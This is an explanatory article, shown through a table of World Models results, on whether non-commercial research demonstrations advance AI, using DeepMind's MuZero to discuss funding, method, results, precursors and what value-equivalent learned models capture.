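# Non-commercial research demonstrations and the advance of AI capabilities

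## What counts as a non-commercial research demonstration?

A research demonstration in artificial intelligence (AI) is a working system or experiment, made public, that shows for the first time that something is possible. A well-known example is MuZero, a program from the London laboratory DeepMind that learned Go, chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and 57 Atari video games without being given the rules. DeepMind had no product to sell when it published the work. Whether such work advances AI, and how much credit it deserves relative to work on products, depends a good deal on how one defines "non-commercial" and "advance".

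A capability is a task that an AI system can do, or a level of performance that it can reach on a task. For example, playing legal chess is one capability and beating a grandmaster is another. A product is any good or service, as in the OECD's *Frascati Manual 2015*, an international handbook for measuring research and development (R&D). A system can be a demonstration first and a product later, or both at once.

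Tic-tac-toe can illustrate how a demonstration differs from a benchmark and a theorem, which often appear alongside it. A program that starts out knowing nothing about the game and, after several thousand rounds, never loses is a demonstration. A benchmark is a fixed test that yields a score, such as the number of wins in a thousand games against the same opponent, and a low score is as valid a result as a high one. A theorem is a statement with a proof, such as the fact that neither player can force a win, which anyone can establish by working through every line of play. The proof covers all possible players, whereas the program shows only that one method worked at least once, in conditions its maker chose. If the program had failed, that would not tell us whether another method could succeed.

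### Learning a game by trial and error

MuZero was trained by reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn more reward. The vocabulary is easier to learn with tic-tac-toe as the example than with Go.

The *environment* is the game or world the system acts in and gets observations and rewards from. Here it is the board, the rules and the opponent. The program, playing crosses, observes the position and gets a reward of 1 for a win and 0 for a draw or a loss. Nobody tells it which moves were good. Its *policy* is the rule or set of probabilities it uses to pick its next move. The *value* of a position is the program's estimate of the total future reward from there. Since the only reward is 1 for winning, this is its estimated chance of winning.

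One simple method keeps a table with a number for every position. Positions with three crosses in a row start at 1, lost and drawn positions at 0, and all the others at 0.5, as a guess. The policy is to make the move that leads to the highest number, apart from an occasional random move to try things out. After each ordinary move the program nudges the number for the earlier position towards the number for the later one:

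$$V(S_t) \leftarrow V(S_t) + \alpha\,[V(S_{t+1}) - V(S_t)]$$

Here $S_t$ is the position before the move, $S_{t+1}$ is the position after it, $V$ is the entry in the table, and $\alpha$ is a small fraction that sets how far the entry moves. If $\alpha = 0.1$ and the program has just won from a position valued at 0.5, that position's entry rises to 0.5 + 0.1 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.55. The next time play passes through that position, the entry for the preceding position rises from 0.5 to 0.505. Over many games, the effect of wins spreads back towards the opening moves.

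In *self-play*, the system generates its own data by playing against itself. In noughts and crosses, for example, a second copy of the program plays noughts, so the opponent improves along with the learner.

This program still has help. To compare its moves it must know what the board will look like after each of them, and the programmer wrote that in. Take it away, and leave only a picture of the board and nine unlabelled buttons. Now the program has to find out from experience what pressing a button leads to. A *learned model* is a part of the system, acquired in training, that predicts what follows from an action. With one, the program can try out sequences of moves internally before it presses anything. MuZero plans in this way, though its model predicts only what bears on the choice of move and not the whole board. (Confusingly, people also call an entire trained system a "model".)

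*Training compute* is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a system, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Each update to the tic-tac-toe program's table takes one subtraction, one multiplication and one addition. A game lasts at most nine moves, so the updates for a million games of self-play take at most 27 million operations, which a phone can do in a moment. Bigger games have too many positions for a table. Backgammon has around $10^{20}$, so a program needs a neural network to estimate values for positions it hasn't seen, and each estimate takes many operations. Searching ahead multiplies the number of operations. In *Mastering Atari, Go, chess and shogi by planning with a learned model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2020), MuZero ran 800 simulations for each move in the board games. The word "non-commercial" becomes a problem here because very few people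 can pay for the Go program, while anyone can pay for the tic-tac-toe one.

### Who paid, what they wanted, and what they did with the result

A demonstration is non-commercial if its makers did not aim to sell the result. In practice, people conflate three tests: who paid, what the funder and the researchers wanted, and whether they sold the result or published it. These tests classify the same demonstration differently often enough that each answer is worth recording separately.

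The OECD's Frascati Manual defines basic research by its aim, as work to gain knowledge "without any particular application or use in view". It adds that researchers usually publish the results and do not generally sell them. The definition partly separates the purpose of research from the type of institution that does it, since firms may do basic research too, although universities do most of it.

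Suppose five makers each build the tic-tac-toe learner with the nine buttons, using identical code, before anyone else has built one.

| Maker | Who pays | What they want | What they do with the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| University group on a grant | A public funder or a foundation | Knowledge, publications, trained students | Publish a paper, often with code |
| Non-profit laboratory | Donors or grant-makers | Whatever the charter sets out | Usually publish; may also charge for access |
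| Hobbyist | The hobbyist | Curiosity, skill, the respect of peers | Post the code |
| Corporate laboratory, no product attached | The parent company | Knowledge, and perhaps a later use | Publish a paper, sometimes after filing a patent |
| Company previewing a product | The company and its investors | Customers | Show it, then sell it |

A university group is the clearest case, though its funder may have interests of its own. In the late 1970s, Andrew Barto and Richard Sutton began the work that grew into modern reinforcement learning on a project at the University of Massachusetts Amherst. The project, funded by the United States Air Force through its Office of Scientific Research, was meant to assess the scientific merit of a set of ideas about learning. That purpose makes it non-commercial by any of the tests, though hardly disinterested. Contract research is a more doubtful case because,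 as the OECD notes, it can restrict what a university may pass on.

Non-profit status doesn't guarantee that a demonstration is non-commercial, because it limits what owners can take out of an organisation but still lets the organisation charge for what it builds. A hobbyist has no funder to please, but one who hopes to found a company on their program already has a commercial aim. Someone working alone can still do research in the OECD's sense, provided they plan and budget the work. Someone who merely copies an existing program demonstrates nothing new. The OECD likewise excludes copying and reverse engineering from business R&D, but accepts that an attempt to reproduce a result can produce new knowledge if it reveals discrepancies.

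The company with a product on the way fails all three tests. It may still have made a research demonstration if nobody had shown such a learner before. That depends largely on how much was still uncertain when the company built the learner. The OECD counts a prototype as R&D when engineers use it to test an idea that may well fail, but excludes pre-production units built to obtain certification. *Defining Experimental Development* (Estonian Research Council, 2019) gives the example of an air defence system. Once the system works, a small batch made for operational trials is pre-production and no longer R&D, though faults found in the trials may require more R&D. A polished launch event for a finished AI system is more like the trial batch than the prototype.

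Publication is weak evidence of a company's motive, because a company can publish one thing in order to sell another. Zhao, Zhao and Zhang (2026), in *Exploring Novelty Differences between Industry and Academia*, list what firms gain by giving AI research away: outside developers who reduce maintenance costs, income from technical services, access to other people's knowledge, and a bigger market.

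### MuZero, the hard case

The money for MuZero clearly came from Alphabet, the parent company of Google and owner of DeepMind. Bloomberg's *Google’s DeepMind AI Research Costs Stretch Into the Billions* (2020) reports that DeepMind took in £265.5 million in 2019, the year of the first MuZero paper, largely for research and development on behalf of its owner. It lost £476.6 million that year, and a Google unit in Ireland waived repayment of a £1.1 billion loan. These figures cover the whole company, not just MuZero.

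The aim is harder to determine. Schrittwieser and colleagues begin their paper with a scientific problem: programs that plan ahead need the rules or an accurate simulator, which keeps them out of robotics, industrial control and intelligent assistants. They name fields of use but no product. *MuZero* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2020), the post that announced the paper, presents the work as a step towards general-purpose algorithms. The OECD's category of "oriented basic research" seems to fit. It covers work that people expect to yield a broad base of knowledge for solving present or future problems.

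A company's statements about its own motives deserve some skepticism, and DeepMind's have varied. In its accounts for 2020, DeepMind stated its mission as solving intelligence "to advance science and humanity", and reported in the same passage that it provided research services to other companies in the group. In its accounts for 2024, it described its speciality as AI systems development.

The patent is better evidence, because it cost money and pays off mainly if somebody uses the invention. The European Patent Office's *PLANNING FOR AGENT CONTROL USING LEARNED HIDDEN STATES* (2022) gives a priority date of 28 January 2020, about two months after the preprint, and lists later applications in Europe, the United States, China, Japan, South Korea and Canada. Companies also take out patents to protect themselves from others' patents, so the filing shows that DeepMind wanted to keep the option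 of commercial use, but not that it planned to sell anything.

DeepMind published the MuZero result, first as a preprint in November 2019 and then in *Nature* in December 2020, and sold nothing. But it was already looking into real-world applications when the *Nature* article came out, according to IEEE Spectrum's *DeepMind's New AI Masters Games Without Even Being Taught the Rules*. The BBC's *DeepMind's AI agent MuZero could turbocharge YouTube* reported that DeepMind was trying MuZero on video encoding, where it might cut YouTube's costs. In February 2022 the press reported that YouTube had adopted it, including Kahn (2022) in *YouTube video streaming now using A.I. that mastered chess and Go*. Even then, Alphabet was using MuZero to run a service more cheaply, not selling it to anyone.

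It is sensible to classify a demonstration as of its publication date and note later uses, such as the one at YouTube, separately. If later use could make a demonstration commercial, every demonstration that proved useful would stop counting as non-commercial, and non-commercial work would contribute nothing by definition. At publication, MuZero was commercial in its funding, mixed in its aim, and non-commercial only in that DeepMind published it with nothing for sale. Anyone who calls it a triumph of non-commercial research is relying entirely on how it was published.

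### Three ways to advance capabilities

A non-commercial demonstration counts as an advance in AI only if it introduces a new capability, supplies a method that others use, or persuades others that a goal is within reach.

Showing that a demonstration is a new capability requires a record of the best that earlier systems managed on the same task under the same conditions. Independent replication also helps. The conditions matter as much as the score. MuZero matched DeepMind's earlier program AlphaZero at Go, chess and shogi without being given the rules, which AlphaZero had. Its superhuman chess was therefore new only as a capability of programs that aren't given the rules. The tic-tac-toe learner is the extreme case, since perfect play is trivial for any program that has the rules.

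Claims about method need a different kind of evidence: a later system that contains the method, and a comparison of that system with and without it. Citations are not enough, because researchers cite a lot of work that they never build on. Novelty is not enough either, because an unusual combination of methods may work no better than the old one. Zhao and colleagues scored 17,783 conference papers and 25,305 American patents on language processing by how unusual a combination of methods, tools, datasets and metrics each contained. They found that academic work was more novel, especially among patents, but their scores do not measure whether the new combinations worked better.

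The YouTube case provides partial evidence. DeepMind's *MuZero’s first step from research into the real world* (2022) describes using MuZero to replace the standard component that decides how heavily to compress each frame of a video. It reports an average saving of 4% in bitrate, the amount of data needed to send the video, on part of YouTube's live traffic. The company measured this saving itself and compared MuZero with the component it replaced, so another learning method might have done as well. The engineers also had to add a scheme that scores each attempt as a win or a loss against the system's past performance, so not all of the 4% can be credited to the original demonstration. Because the user was a sister company, the case provides little evidence about whether outsiders could have adopted the method.

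Persuasion is the hardest of the three to establish. A rival laboratory with no access to the paper or code might learn from a headline that the tic-tac-toe learner works, and start a project it would otherwise have put off. Showing that the headline had this effect would require dated evidence of what people believed and spent before and after it, such as forecasts, budgets, project start dates and accounts from the decision-makers. Even a sharp change in spending might have another cause, such as cheaper chips arriving in the same year. Recollections from years later are still less reliable, because people recounting a decision tend to give it a turning point.

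## How did MuZero learn games without being given the rules?

MuZero was the fourth in a line of DeepMind game programs, and each after the first did without something its predecessor had needed. The first, AlphaGo, started with the rules of Go and a large collection of human games. Its neural networks learned to imitate expert players' moves and then improved through self-play. AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, in October 2015 and Lee Sedol, winner of 18 international titles, in March 2016.

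AlphaGo Zero, described in *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017), learned without human games. It started from random play, given only the rules, and won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee. In announcing it, Silver and Hassabis (2017) wrote that DeepMind wanted to do without human knowledge because, for some problems, it is "too expensive, too unreliable or simply unavailable".

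The next step was to stop relying on features specific to Go. A Go position is strategically the same when rotated or reflected, so AlphaGo Zero could turn each position into eight training examples. This doesn't work in chess, because pawns move in only one direction. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) dropped this step and applied one algorithm, AlphaZero, to Go, chess and shogi. They trained a separate network for each game but kept the same settings, apart from the amount of random noise that makes the program explore.

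AlphaZero then played 100 games each of chess, shogi and Go against a leading program. It won 28 and drew 72 against Stockfish at chess, won 90 and lost 8 against Elmo at shogi, and beat a version of AlphaGo Zero with three days' training by 60 to 40 at Go. The chess result drew complaints because Stockfish had little memory and a fixed minute per move, which one of its developers considered a poor way to run it. DeepMind later repeated the match over 1,000 games in more usual conditions, and AlphaZero won 155 and lost 6. MuZero's strength in the board games is measured against AlphaZero's.

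AlphaZero still needed the rules to plan. According to Schrittwieser and colleagues, its search used them to work out the position after an imagined move, find the legal moves in that position, and recognise when the game had ended. MuZero uses a learned model for all three.

| Program | Published | Human games | Rules used in the search | Games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 2016 | Yes | Yes | Go |
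| AlphaGo Zero | 2017 | No | Yes | Go |
| AlphaZero | 2017 | No | Yes | Go, chess, shogi |
| MuZero | 2019 (preprint), 2020 (*Nature*) | No | No, except for the legal moves in the current position | Go, chess, shogi, 57 Atari games |

### Three functions in place of the rules

MuZero's model consists of three functions, all of them neural networks. The *representation function* $h$ takes what the program has observed up to now and turns it into an array of numbers called a hidden state:

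$$s^0 = h_\theta(o_1, \dots, o_t)$$

The *dynamics function* $g$ takes a hidden state and an imagined action. It returns the reward it expects from that action and a new hidden state:

$$r^k, s^k = g_\theta(s^{k-1}, a^k)$$

The *prediction function* $f$ takes a hidden state and returns a policy for the next action and a value:

$$\mathbf{p}^k, v^k = f_\theta(s^k)$$

Here $t$ counts real moves, $k$ counts imagined ones, and $\theta$ stands for all the adjustable parameters of the three networks.

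In the tic-tac-toe example, the learner sees a picture of the board and has nine unlabelled buttons. To consider pressing button 5, with the opponent replying on button 1, a MuZero-style program applies $h$ once to the picture. It then applies $g$ to the resulting hidden state together with "button 5", and applies $g$ again to the new hidden state together with "button 1". At each stage, $f$ estimates how good the situation is.

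Schrittwieser and colleagues trained the functions only to predict the reward, the policy and the value correctly. The networks could encode situations in any way that served those predictions, so the hidden state did not need to contain crosses and noughts, or enough information to redraw the board. Other researchers later studied whether the hidden states come to resemble the real game anyway.

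Earlier programs with learned models usually predicted the next observation, down to the pixels of a video game screen. Most of those pixels don't affect what to do next, and small errors accumulate when a program feeds its own predictions back in as input. Pixel prediction is also slow. In Atari, MuZero's representation function receives the last 32 screens and the last 32 actions, about 1.2 million numbers in total. It compresses these into a hidden state of about 9,200 numbers, and every imagined step after the first uses only the hidden state.

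### Searching through imagined moves

To choose a move, MuZero combines its model's predictions about the results of actions with Monte Carlo tree search, a method that builds a tree of possible continuations and explores the promising ones most. The search builds the tree through repeated simulations. Each simulation starts at the current position, follows imagined moves through the existing tree, and stops when it reaches a move that isn't in the tree yet.

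At every position along the way, the program picks the move with the highest score:

$$\text{score}(a) = Q(a) + c\,P(a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1 + N(a)}$$

$Q(a)$ is the average value the search has found after move $a$, $P(a)$ is the probability that $f$ gave the move, $N(a)$ is the number of times the search has tried it, and $N$ is the total for all moves from that position. The factor $c$ rises slowly from 1.25 to about 1.29 over 800 simulations. The first term favours moves that have turned out well, and the second favours moves that $f$ gave a high probability and the search has tried less often.

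Suppose $f$ gives move A a probability of 0.5 and move B a probability of 0.3. The search has tried A four times, with an average value of 0.6, and has never tried B, so $Q$ for B is 0. Move A scores 0.6 + 1.25 × 0.5 × 2/5 = 0.85 and move B scores 1.25 × 0.3 × 2/1 = 0.75, so the search tries A again. If A's average stays at 0.6, A now scores 0.83 and B scores 0.84, so the search tries B next.

When a simulation reaches a new move, the program calls $g$ once to get the reward and the next hidden state, and $f$ once to get the policy and value for that state. It adds the state to the tree, then goes back along the path and updates each move's average $Q$ using the predicted rewards and the new value.

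After the search, the program calculates each move's share of the tries from the current position. If it tried move A 600 times out of 800, A's share is 0.75. These shares form the search policy, $\pi$, and during training the program draws its real move from them. The search also produces its own estimate of the current position's value, $\nu$.

The formula needs values between 0 and 1, but Atari scores can range from a few points to a million. MuZero therefore rescales the values using the lowest and highest found so far in the current search tree. The researchers could have given it each game's maximum score instead, but that would have been another piece of outside knowledge.

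### Training the three functions together

MuZero starts with random parameters and plays games, storing each one along with the search policies, search values and rewards. To train, it picks a stored position, applies $h$ to the real observations, and then applies $g$ five times in a row, using the actions it took in that game. This yields predictions for that position and each of the next five steps, which the program can compare with the stored game.

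The loss is a single number that measures how wrong these predictions were, and training adjusts the parameters to reduce it. In the *Nature* version, Schrittwieser and colleagues give it as:

$$l_t(\theta) = \sum_{k=0}^{K} l^p(\pi_{t+k}, \mathbf{p}_t^k) + \sum_{k=0}^{K} l^v(z_{t+k}, v_t^k) + \sum_{k=1}^{K} l^r(u_{t+k}, r_t^k) + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

with $K = 5$. The policy term, $l^p$, compares the probabilities from $f$ with the shares that the search gave to each move. It is small when $f$ puts high probability on the moves that the search tried most. The value term, $l^v$, compares the predicted value with a target $z$. In board games it is simply the squared difference, $(z - v)^2$.

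The reward term, $l^r$, compares the predicted reward with the reward $u$ that the game really paid. Its sum begins at $k = 1$ because no imagined action comes before the starting position. In board games this term is zero, since the only reward is the final result and the value term already covers it. The last term penalises large parameters, which discourages the networks from fitting accidents in the data. (The $c$ in this formula is a small weight and has nothing to do with the $c$ in the search.)

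The value target $z$ depends on the kind of game. In a board game it is the final result: +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. An Atari game may last half an hour, so waiting for the end would be a slow and noisy way to learn. There the program adds up the next few rewards and relies on the search's own estimate for everything after that. With three steps, the target is:

$$z = u_1 + \gamma u_2 + \gamma^2 u_3 + \gamma^3 \nu$$

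The discount $\gamma$ makes later rewards count for less. Suppose the next three rewards are 1, 0 and 2, the discount is 0.9, and the search gives the position after them a value of 10. Then $z$ = 1 + 0.9 × 0 + 0.81 × 2 + 0.729 × 10 = 9.91. If $f$ had predicted 8, training would raise that prediction. In the Atari experiments, the researchers used ten steps and a discount of 0.997, so a reward ten steps away still counted for about 97% of its full value.

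This training works mainly for two reasons. The first is that the search usually finds a better policy than $f$ would on its own, so training $f$ to imitate the search improves $f$, and the next search starts from a better guess. AlphaZero learned in the same way.

Unlike AlphaZero, MuZero trains $f$, $g$ and $h$ together. If its value prediction three imagined steps ahead is wrong, the correction passes back through $f$, three applications of $g$ and then $h$, adjusting all of them. The model can therefore improve only by better predicting what the search uses. A model trained separately to predict screens may get better at drawing clouds without improving the planning.

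### Results on 60 games

Schrittwieser and colleagues trained a separate MuZero for each of the 60 games in the paper. Each training run lasted one million mini-batches, with 2,048 positions per mini-batch in board games and 1,024 in Atari. The search used 800 simulations per move in board games and 50 in Atari, which has far fewer actions to choose from.

MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi. In Go it became slightly stronger than AlphaZero, although its networks did less computation for each position in the tree. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest, without having tested it, that the hidden states may store the results of earlier computation, so that each application of $g$ deepens the analysis.

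For Atari, the researchers scaled each score so that random play counts as 0% and the human testers' score as 100%. At Breakout, for example, random play scores 1.72 points, the human 30.47 and MuZero 864, so MuZero's scaled score is 2,999%. The table gives the medians and means of these percentages over all 57 games. R2D2 and LASER, the best earlier programs in the two data settings, had no learned model.

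| Program | Frames of play per game | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| R2D2 | 37.5 billion | 1,920.6% | 4,024.9% |
| MuZero | 20 billion | 2,041.1% | 4,999.2% |
| LASER | 200 million | 431% | not given |
| MuZero Reanalyze | 200 million | 731.1% | 2,168.9% |

MuZero's lead over R2D2 in the median is modest, though it scored higher in 42 of the 57 games. The gap is much wider with less data. MuZero Reanalyze, a variant, searches old positions again with the newest parameters, which provides new training targets without new games. It also uses each stored position about 20 times as often as the standard version does. A learned model is particularly useful here because the program can search an old position again without recreating it in the game.

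Despite its high average scores, MuZero stayed below the human score in six of the 57 games. It scored 0 points at Montezuma's Revenge, where the human scored 4,753, and did worse than random play at Skiing and Solaris. Montezuma's Revenge requires a long series of correct actions before it gives any reward. A model that learns only from rewards, values and search results probably has very little to learn from until the program happens to earn its first reward, whereas a model that predicts screens would at least learn what the rooms look like.

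Results also varied a good deal between training runs. The team repeated the training ten times on each of five games. At Q*bert, the ten runs averaged 237,394 points with a standard deviation of 193,266, while the main results list 72,276. The error margins in the main results reflect only variation between 1,000 games played after training, so they understate the uncertainty in individual scores. A median over 57 games is less affected by this variation, but the 120-point lead over R2D2 is small enough to warrant replication.

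### How much the search contributed

The researchers ran several experiments to find out what planning added, varying the amount of search or removing it. In Go, the trained program's rating rose by over 1,000 Elo points when they increased its time per move from a tenth of a second to 50 seconds, according to the announcement by Schrittwieser and colleagues, who compare the gain to the gap between a strong amateur and the best professional. On the Elo rating scale, a lead of 1,000 points means an expected score of more than 99%.

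AlphaZero, which searches with the true rules, improved at almost the same rate. This is the best evidence in the paper that MuZero's model of Go was good enough to plan with, since errors in the model should do more damage as the search gets longer. The comparison measures playing strength, though, not whether the model predicts the board correctly.

In Atari, extra search helped much less. Scores rose slightly up to about 100 simulations per move and then levelled off. MuZero did well even with a single simulation, which amounts to playing whatever $f$ recommends. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that search helped less because the model was probably less accurate in Atari than in Go, and because $f$ had already learned most of what search could add by the end of training.

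Two experiments on Ms. Pac-Man suggest that planning does matter in Atari. In the first, the team removed the search and replaced MuZero's training objective with the kind R2D2 uses, keeping the network size and amount of training the same. The altered program matched R2D2's final score, but it learned more slowly than MuZero and finished with a far lower score. In the second, they varied the number of simulations per move during training from 5 to 50, and programs with more search learned faster and ended up with higher scores. So in this game, search helped mostly by improving what the program learned during training. Six simulations per move were enough for the program to learn to play well, even though that is too few to try all eight possible actions.

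Both experiments used the same game, in which MuZero did unusually well, scoring 243,401 points to R2D2's 42,282. They are weak evidence of how much search contributed in the other 56 games.

### What MuZero was still given

MuZero's search worked without the rules, but saying that it trained without them is misleading, because every game it played took place in a simulator programmed with the full rules. The simulator updated the board after each move, determined when the game was over and reported who had won. For Atari, it ran the original game and reported the points.

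The program also received the list of legal moves for the current position, so it could never play an illegal move and didn't have to discover by trial that a bishop can't move like a knight. After the first move, the search could include illegal moves, but $f$ soon gave them almost no probability because they never occurred in the games MuZero trained on. The search could also continue past checkmate, and training taught the network to keep predicting the same result from there.

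The designers also built some knowledge of the games into the form of the inputs and outputs. In chess, the dynamics function receives a move as a starting square, a destination square and any promotion, which is much more informative than an unlabelled number. In Go and shogi the program sees the last eight positions, as AlphaZero did. For chess the designers extended this to 100 so that the program could predict draws correctly, because they knew that a chess game ends after 50 moves by each side without progress. The Atari version relies less on such knowledge, since the program gets raw screens and 18 numbered actions.

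MuZero plans without consulting a simulator. To compare 800 continuations, AlphaZero has to set up arbitrary positions, try a move and go back. This is possible in a chess program but not with a factory or a robot arm, where each action really happens and there is no way to return to the moment before. MuZero needs only an environment that it can act in from start to finish, because it compares possible moves in its own model.

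MuZero still requires a lot of experience. Atari games run at 60 frames a second, so 20 billion frames amount to more than ten years of continuous play for each game. Even the 200 million frames used by MuZero Reanalyze come to about 39 days. A fast simulator can supply that much in hours, but a physical machine can't. The demonstration showed that a program can plan without access to the rules when a computer that has them can quickly generate its experience. MuZero also makes no allowance for chance, because its dynamics function predicts a single outcome for each action, and it does not directly address games with hidden information, such as poker.

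The hardware was also far beyond what most researchers have. The team used third-generation tensor processing units (TPUs), Google's own AI chips. For each board game, they used 1,000 TPUs to generate games by self-play and 16 to train the networks. For each Atari game, they used 32 for play and 8 for training, over 12 hours. This amounts to 480 chip-hours per Atari game and about 27,000 for one run through all 57, not counting any repeats, failed attempts or experiments like those on Ms. Pac-Man. AlphaZero had used 5,000 first-generation TPUs for self-play and 64 second-generation TPUs for training, but the chips differ too much for the counts to show which program needed more computation.

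### Where the idea came from

Schrittwieser and colleagues credit several earlier systems with learning a model that predicts only what matters for planning. They trace the idea to the predictron, which David Silver, Hado van Hasselt and others at DeepMind published in 2017. The predictron learned an abstract model whose imagined rewards, starting from a given situation, added up to the same total as the real ones, a property the MuZero paper calls value equivalence. The model's steps did not have to correspond to anything in the real environment. But the predictron had no actions, so it could estimate how well things would go but could not compare choices.

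Other groups built networks that included actions in their planning. In 2016, Aviv Tamar, Yi Wu and colleagues introduced value iteration networks, which have a planning procedure built in. In 2018, Gregory Farquhar, Tim Rocktäschel and colleagues made TreeQN, a network shaped like a search tree. At the University of Michigan, Oh, Singh and Lee (2017) asked in *Value Prediction Network* whether a program could plan without predicting future observations. Schrittwieser and colleagues describe the resulting system as perhaps the closest to MuZero.

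Their network has four parts, which correspond closely to MuZero's three functions. One part encodes the observation as an abstract state, as $h$ does. Two more predict the next abstract state and the reward, both of which $g$ predicts in MuZero. The last estimates the value, whereas $f$ estimates both the value and the policy. The Michigan program had no learned policy to suggest which moves were worth considering, so it looked one step ahead, kept the four options with the best estimates and searched further only from those. In Atari it planned three steps ahead.

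The Michigan experiments include a clean comparison that the MuZero paper lacks. Oh and colleagues built a second program that planned in the same way but predicted the next observation instead of values. They ran both programs in a small maze where the player had to collect as many objects as possible within a time limit. When nothing in the maze was random, the two did equally well, with average rewards of 9.29 for the value predictor and 9.30 for the observation predictor. When the objects moved at random and actions sometimes repeated, the value predictor scored 8.11 and the observation predictor 7.55.

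The authors' explanation is that the observation predictor produced a blurred average of all possible futures, and the value of that blurred picture is not the average value of the individual futures. Their network also beat a version of DQN, a standard program without planning, at seven of nine Atari games.

This precursor is much less commercial than MuZero by the tests in the previous section. The United States National Science Foundation supported the work with a grant, two of the three authors worked only at the university, and they released the code. The third, Honglak Lee, also worked at Google Brain, then one of Google's AI research groups, so the work was not entirely separate from industry. Oh and colleagues write that the predictron partly inspired their network, so a company's published research influenced a university project that in turn anticipated the same company's MuZero.

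It's unclear from the citation how much the MuZero team took from Michigan, since DeepMind already had the predictron and might have added actions to it without help. No precursor had a learned policy to guide the search, combined with AlphaZero's training loop and the computing power to run it for a million steps on each game. The earlier systems had shown that the idea worked in mazes and a handful of Atari games, and MuZero used it to match a world-class Go program that had been given the rules.

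## What do systems trained without the rules actually learn about them?

The statement that MuZero worked out the rules for itself combines several claims that need separate evidence. *Deep Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for High-Dimensional Problems, a Survey* (2020), for example, describes it as learning to play "after having learned the rules of the games from scratch". The weakest claim is that the system does its task well. A stronger claim is that it contains an internal model that tracks the environment, so that something inside it changes as the board changes. An even stronger claim is that this model stays accurate in situations unlike those in training.

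If the tic-tac-toe learner with nine unlabelled buttons never loses, we know that it plays well. To find out whether it tracks the board, a researcher would have to look inside it for numbers that vary with the contents of each square, then alter those numbers and see whether its moves change to match. To find out how far its model extends, the researcher might start it from a position that never comes up in its own games, or reward it for losing. A program that had merely memorised a good reply to every position it met would also never lose, but it would fail these other tests.

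### A model that only has to get the values right

MuZero's model is what *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls "value-equivalent", so it need not represent the rules. Grimm, Barreto, Singh and Silver set out the principle of value equivalence in 2020, arguing that how one builds a model should depend on its intended use.

The definition starts from a standard calculation in reinforcement learning, the Bellman update. Take a policy $\pi$ and any guess $v$ about how much later situations are worth. In an environment without chance, the update for a situation $s$ is:

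$$(T_\pi v)(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\,[\,r(s,a) + \gamma\, v(s')\,]$$

Here $r(s,a)$ is the reward for action $a$, $s'$ is the next situation, and $\gamma$ is the discount. A model is value equivalent, for a given set of policies and guesses, if the calculation gives the same result with the model's rewards and next states as with the real ones. This condition can cover one step or many. As the number of steps grows without limit, the guess stops affecting the result, and the model has to give the true total value of every policy in the set.

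Many models can pass this test, including some that discard most of the information about the game. In some tic-tac-toe positions with two empty squares, neither player can complete a line. Every continuation is a draw, so a value-equivalent model may use the same hidden state for all these positions. A program could plan perfectly with that model, though nobody could tell from its hidden state where the noughts and crosses are.

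Planning with a model is guaranteed to find the best possible plan only if the model is accurate for every deterministic policy, meaning every fixed way of choosing one action in each situation. MuZero trains only on games it played itself, so training corrects its model only for the kinds of play that occur in those games.

In *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023), He, Moerland and colleagues at Delft University of Technology and Leiden University tested how much this restricts the model. They trained 30 MuZero agents to balance a pole on a moving cart, 30 to land a simulated spacecraft, and 20 to play the Atari game Breakout. They then compared the total discounted reward that the model predicted for sequences of actions with the total from the real game.

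The predictions were almost exact for a step or two ahead, but the errors grew with the number of steps, even when the agent was evaluating its own current policy over no more steps than it had practised in training. Across all possible short sequences of actions, the predictions were worse for those the agent was less likely to choose. In the pole and spacecraft tasks, models from early in training badly misjudged the better policies that the same agents learned later. This limits planning, because a search can't find a better policy if the model undervalues it.

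He and colleagues then had the agents search without the learned policy suggesting moves, and replaced the value network with random play inside the model, so that the result would depend on the model alone. This search worked to some extent with the pole, though far less well than with the true rules, and failed completely in the other two games. When the learned policy suggested moves again, planning beat the policy alone in the pole and spacecraft tasks but not in Breakout. The policy therefore seems to keep MuZero's search among actions that the model can predict, a role it doesn't have in AlphaZero.

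This is consistent with the Go result, where MuZero gained almost as much from longer searches as AlphaZero did with the true rules. The learned policy and value network guided those searches, so they mostly went through positions resembling MuZero's own games. The Go result therefore shows only that the model was good enough in the positions the policy led the search to. He and colleagues did not test any board games. They also cite an earlier study by de Vries and others, who found that the states MuZero predicts can drift far from those it computes from real observations.

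Their findings may not apply to MuZero's successors either. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that EfficientZero adds a penalty for mispredicting its own next hidden state. The model can therefore learn from every step, including those that earn no reward.

### Practising inside a learned game

A model that predicts what the screen will show has to represent more of the game than MuZero's does. The best-known early example is in *World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018). David Ha worked at Google Brain, and Jürgen Schmidhuber at the Swiss research institute IDSIA and the company NNAISENSE. They presented the work as distilling ideas that Schmidhuber had been publishing since 1990, when computers were too slow to try them on video.

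The agent had three parts. One network compressed each video frame into 32 or 64 numbers. A second network, which had a memory, used the current numbers and the action to predict the probabilities of the next ones. A very small controller, with 867 adjustable parameters in the first experiment, chose the actions. The first two parts learned from 10,000 recordings of random play, without any information about the score, and each took less than an hour to train on one graphics processor.

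In a car-racing game, the agent averaged 906 points over 100 random tracks, above the 900 at which the game counts as solved. Ha and Schmidhuber knew of no earlier program that had reached 900. Without the predictive network, the same kind of controller averaged 632 and wobbled off the road at sharp corners. In this experiment, the agent used the network's internal state as an extra input but didn't search through the network's predictions to plan, so the improvement came from the information in the network.

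The second experiment shows more about the model itself. In a scenario from the shooting game Doom, monsters throw fireballs across a room and the player has to dodge them for as long as possible, up to 2,100 time steps. Ha and Schmidhuber trained the controller entirely inside the learned model, which generated its own monsters and fireballs, then moved the controller to the real game. A setting called temperature controlled how random the model's predictions were.

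| Temperature | Average score in the learned model | Average score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |
| Random play | – | 210 |

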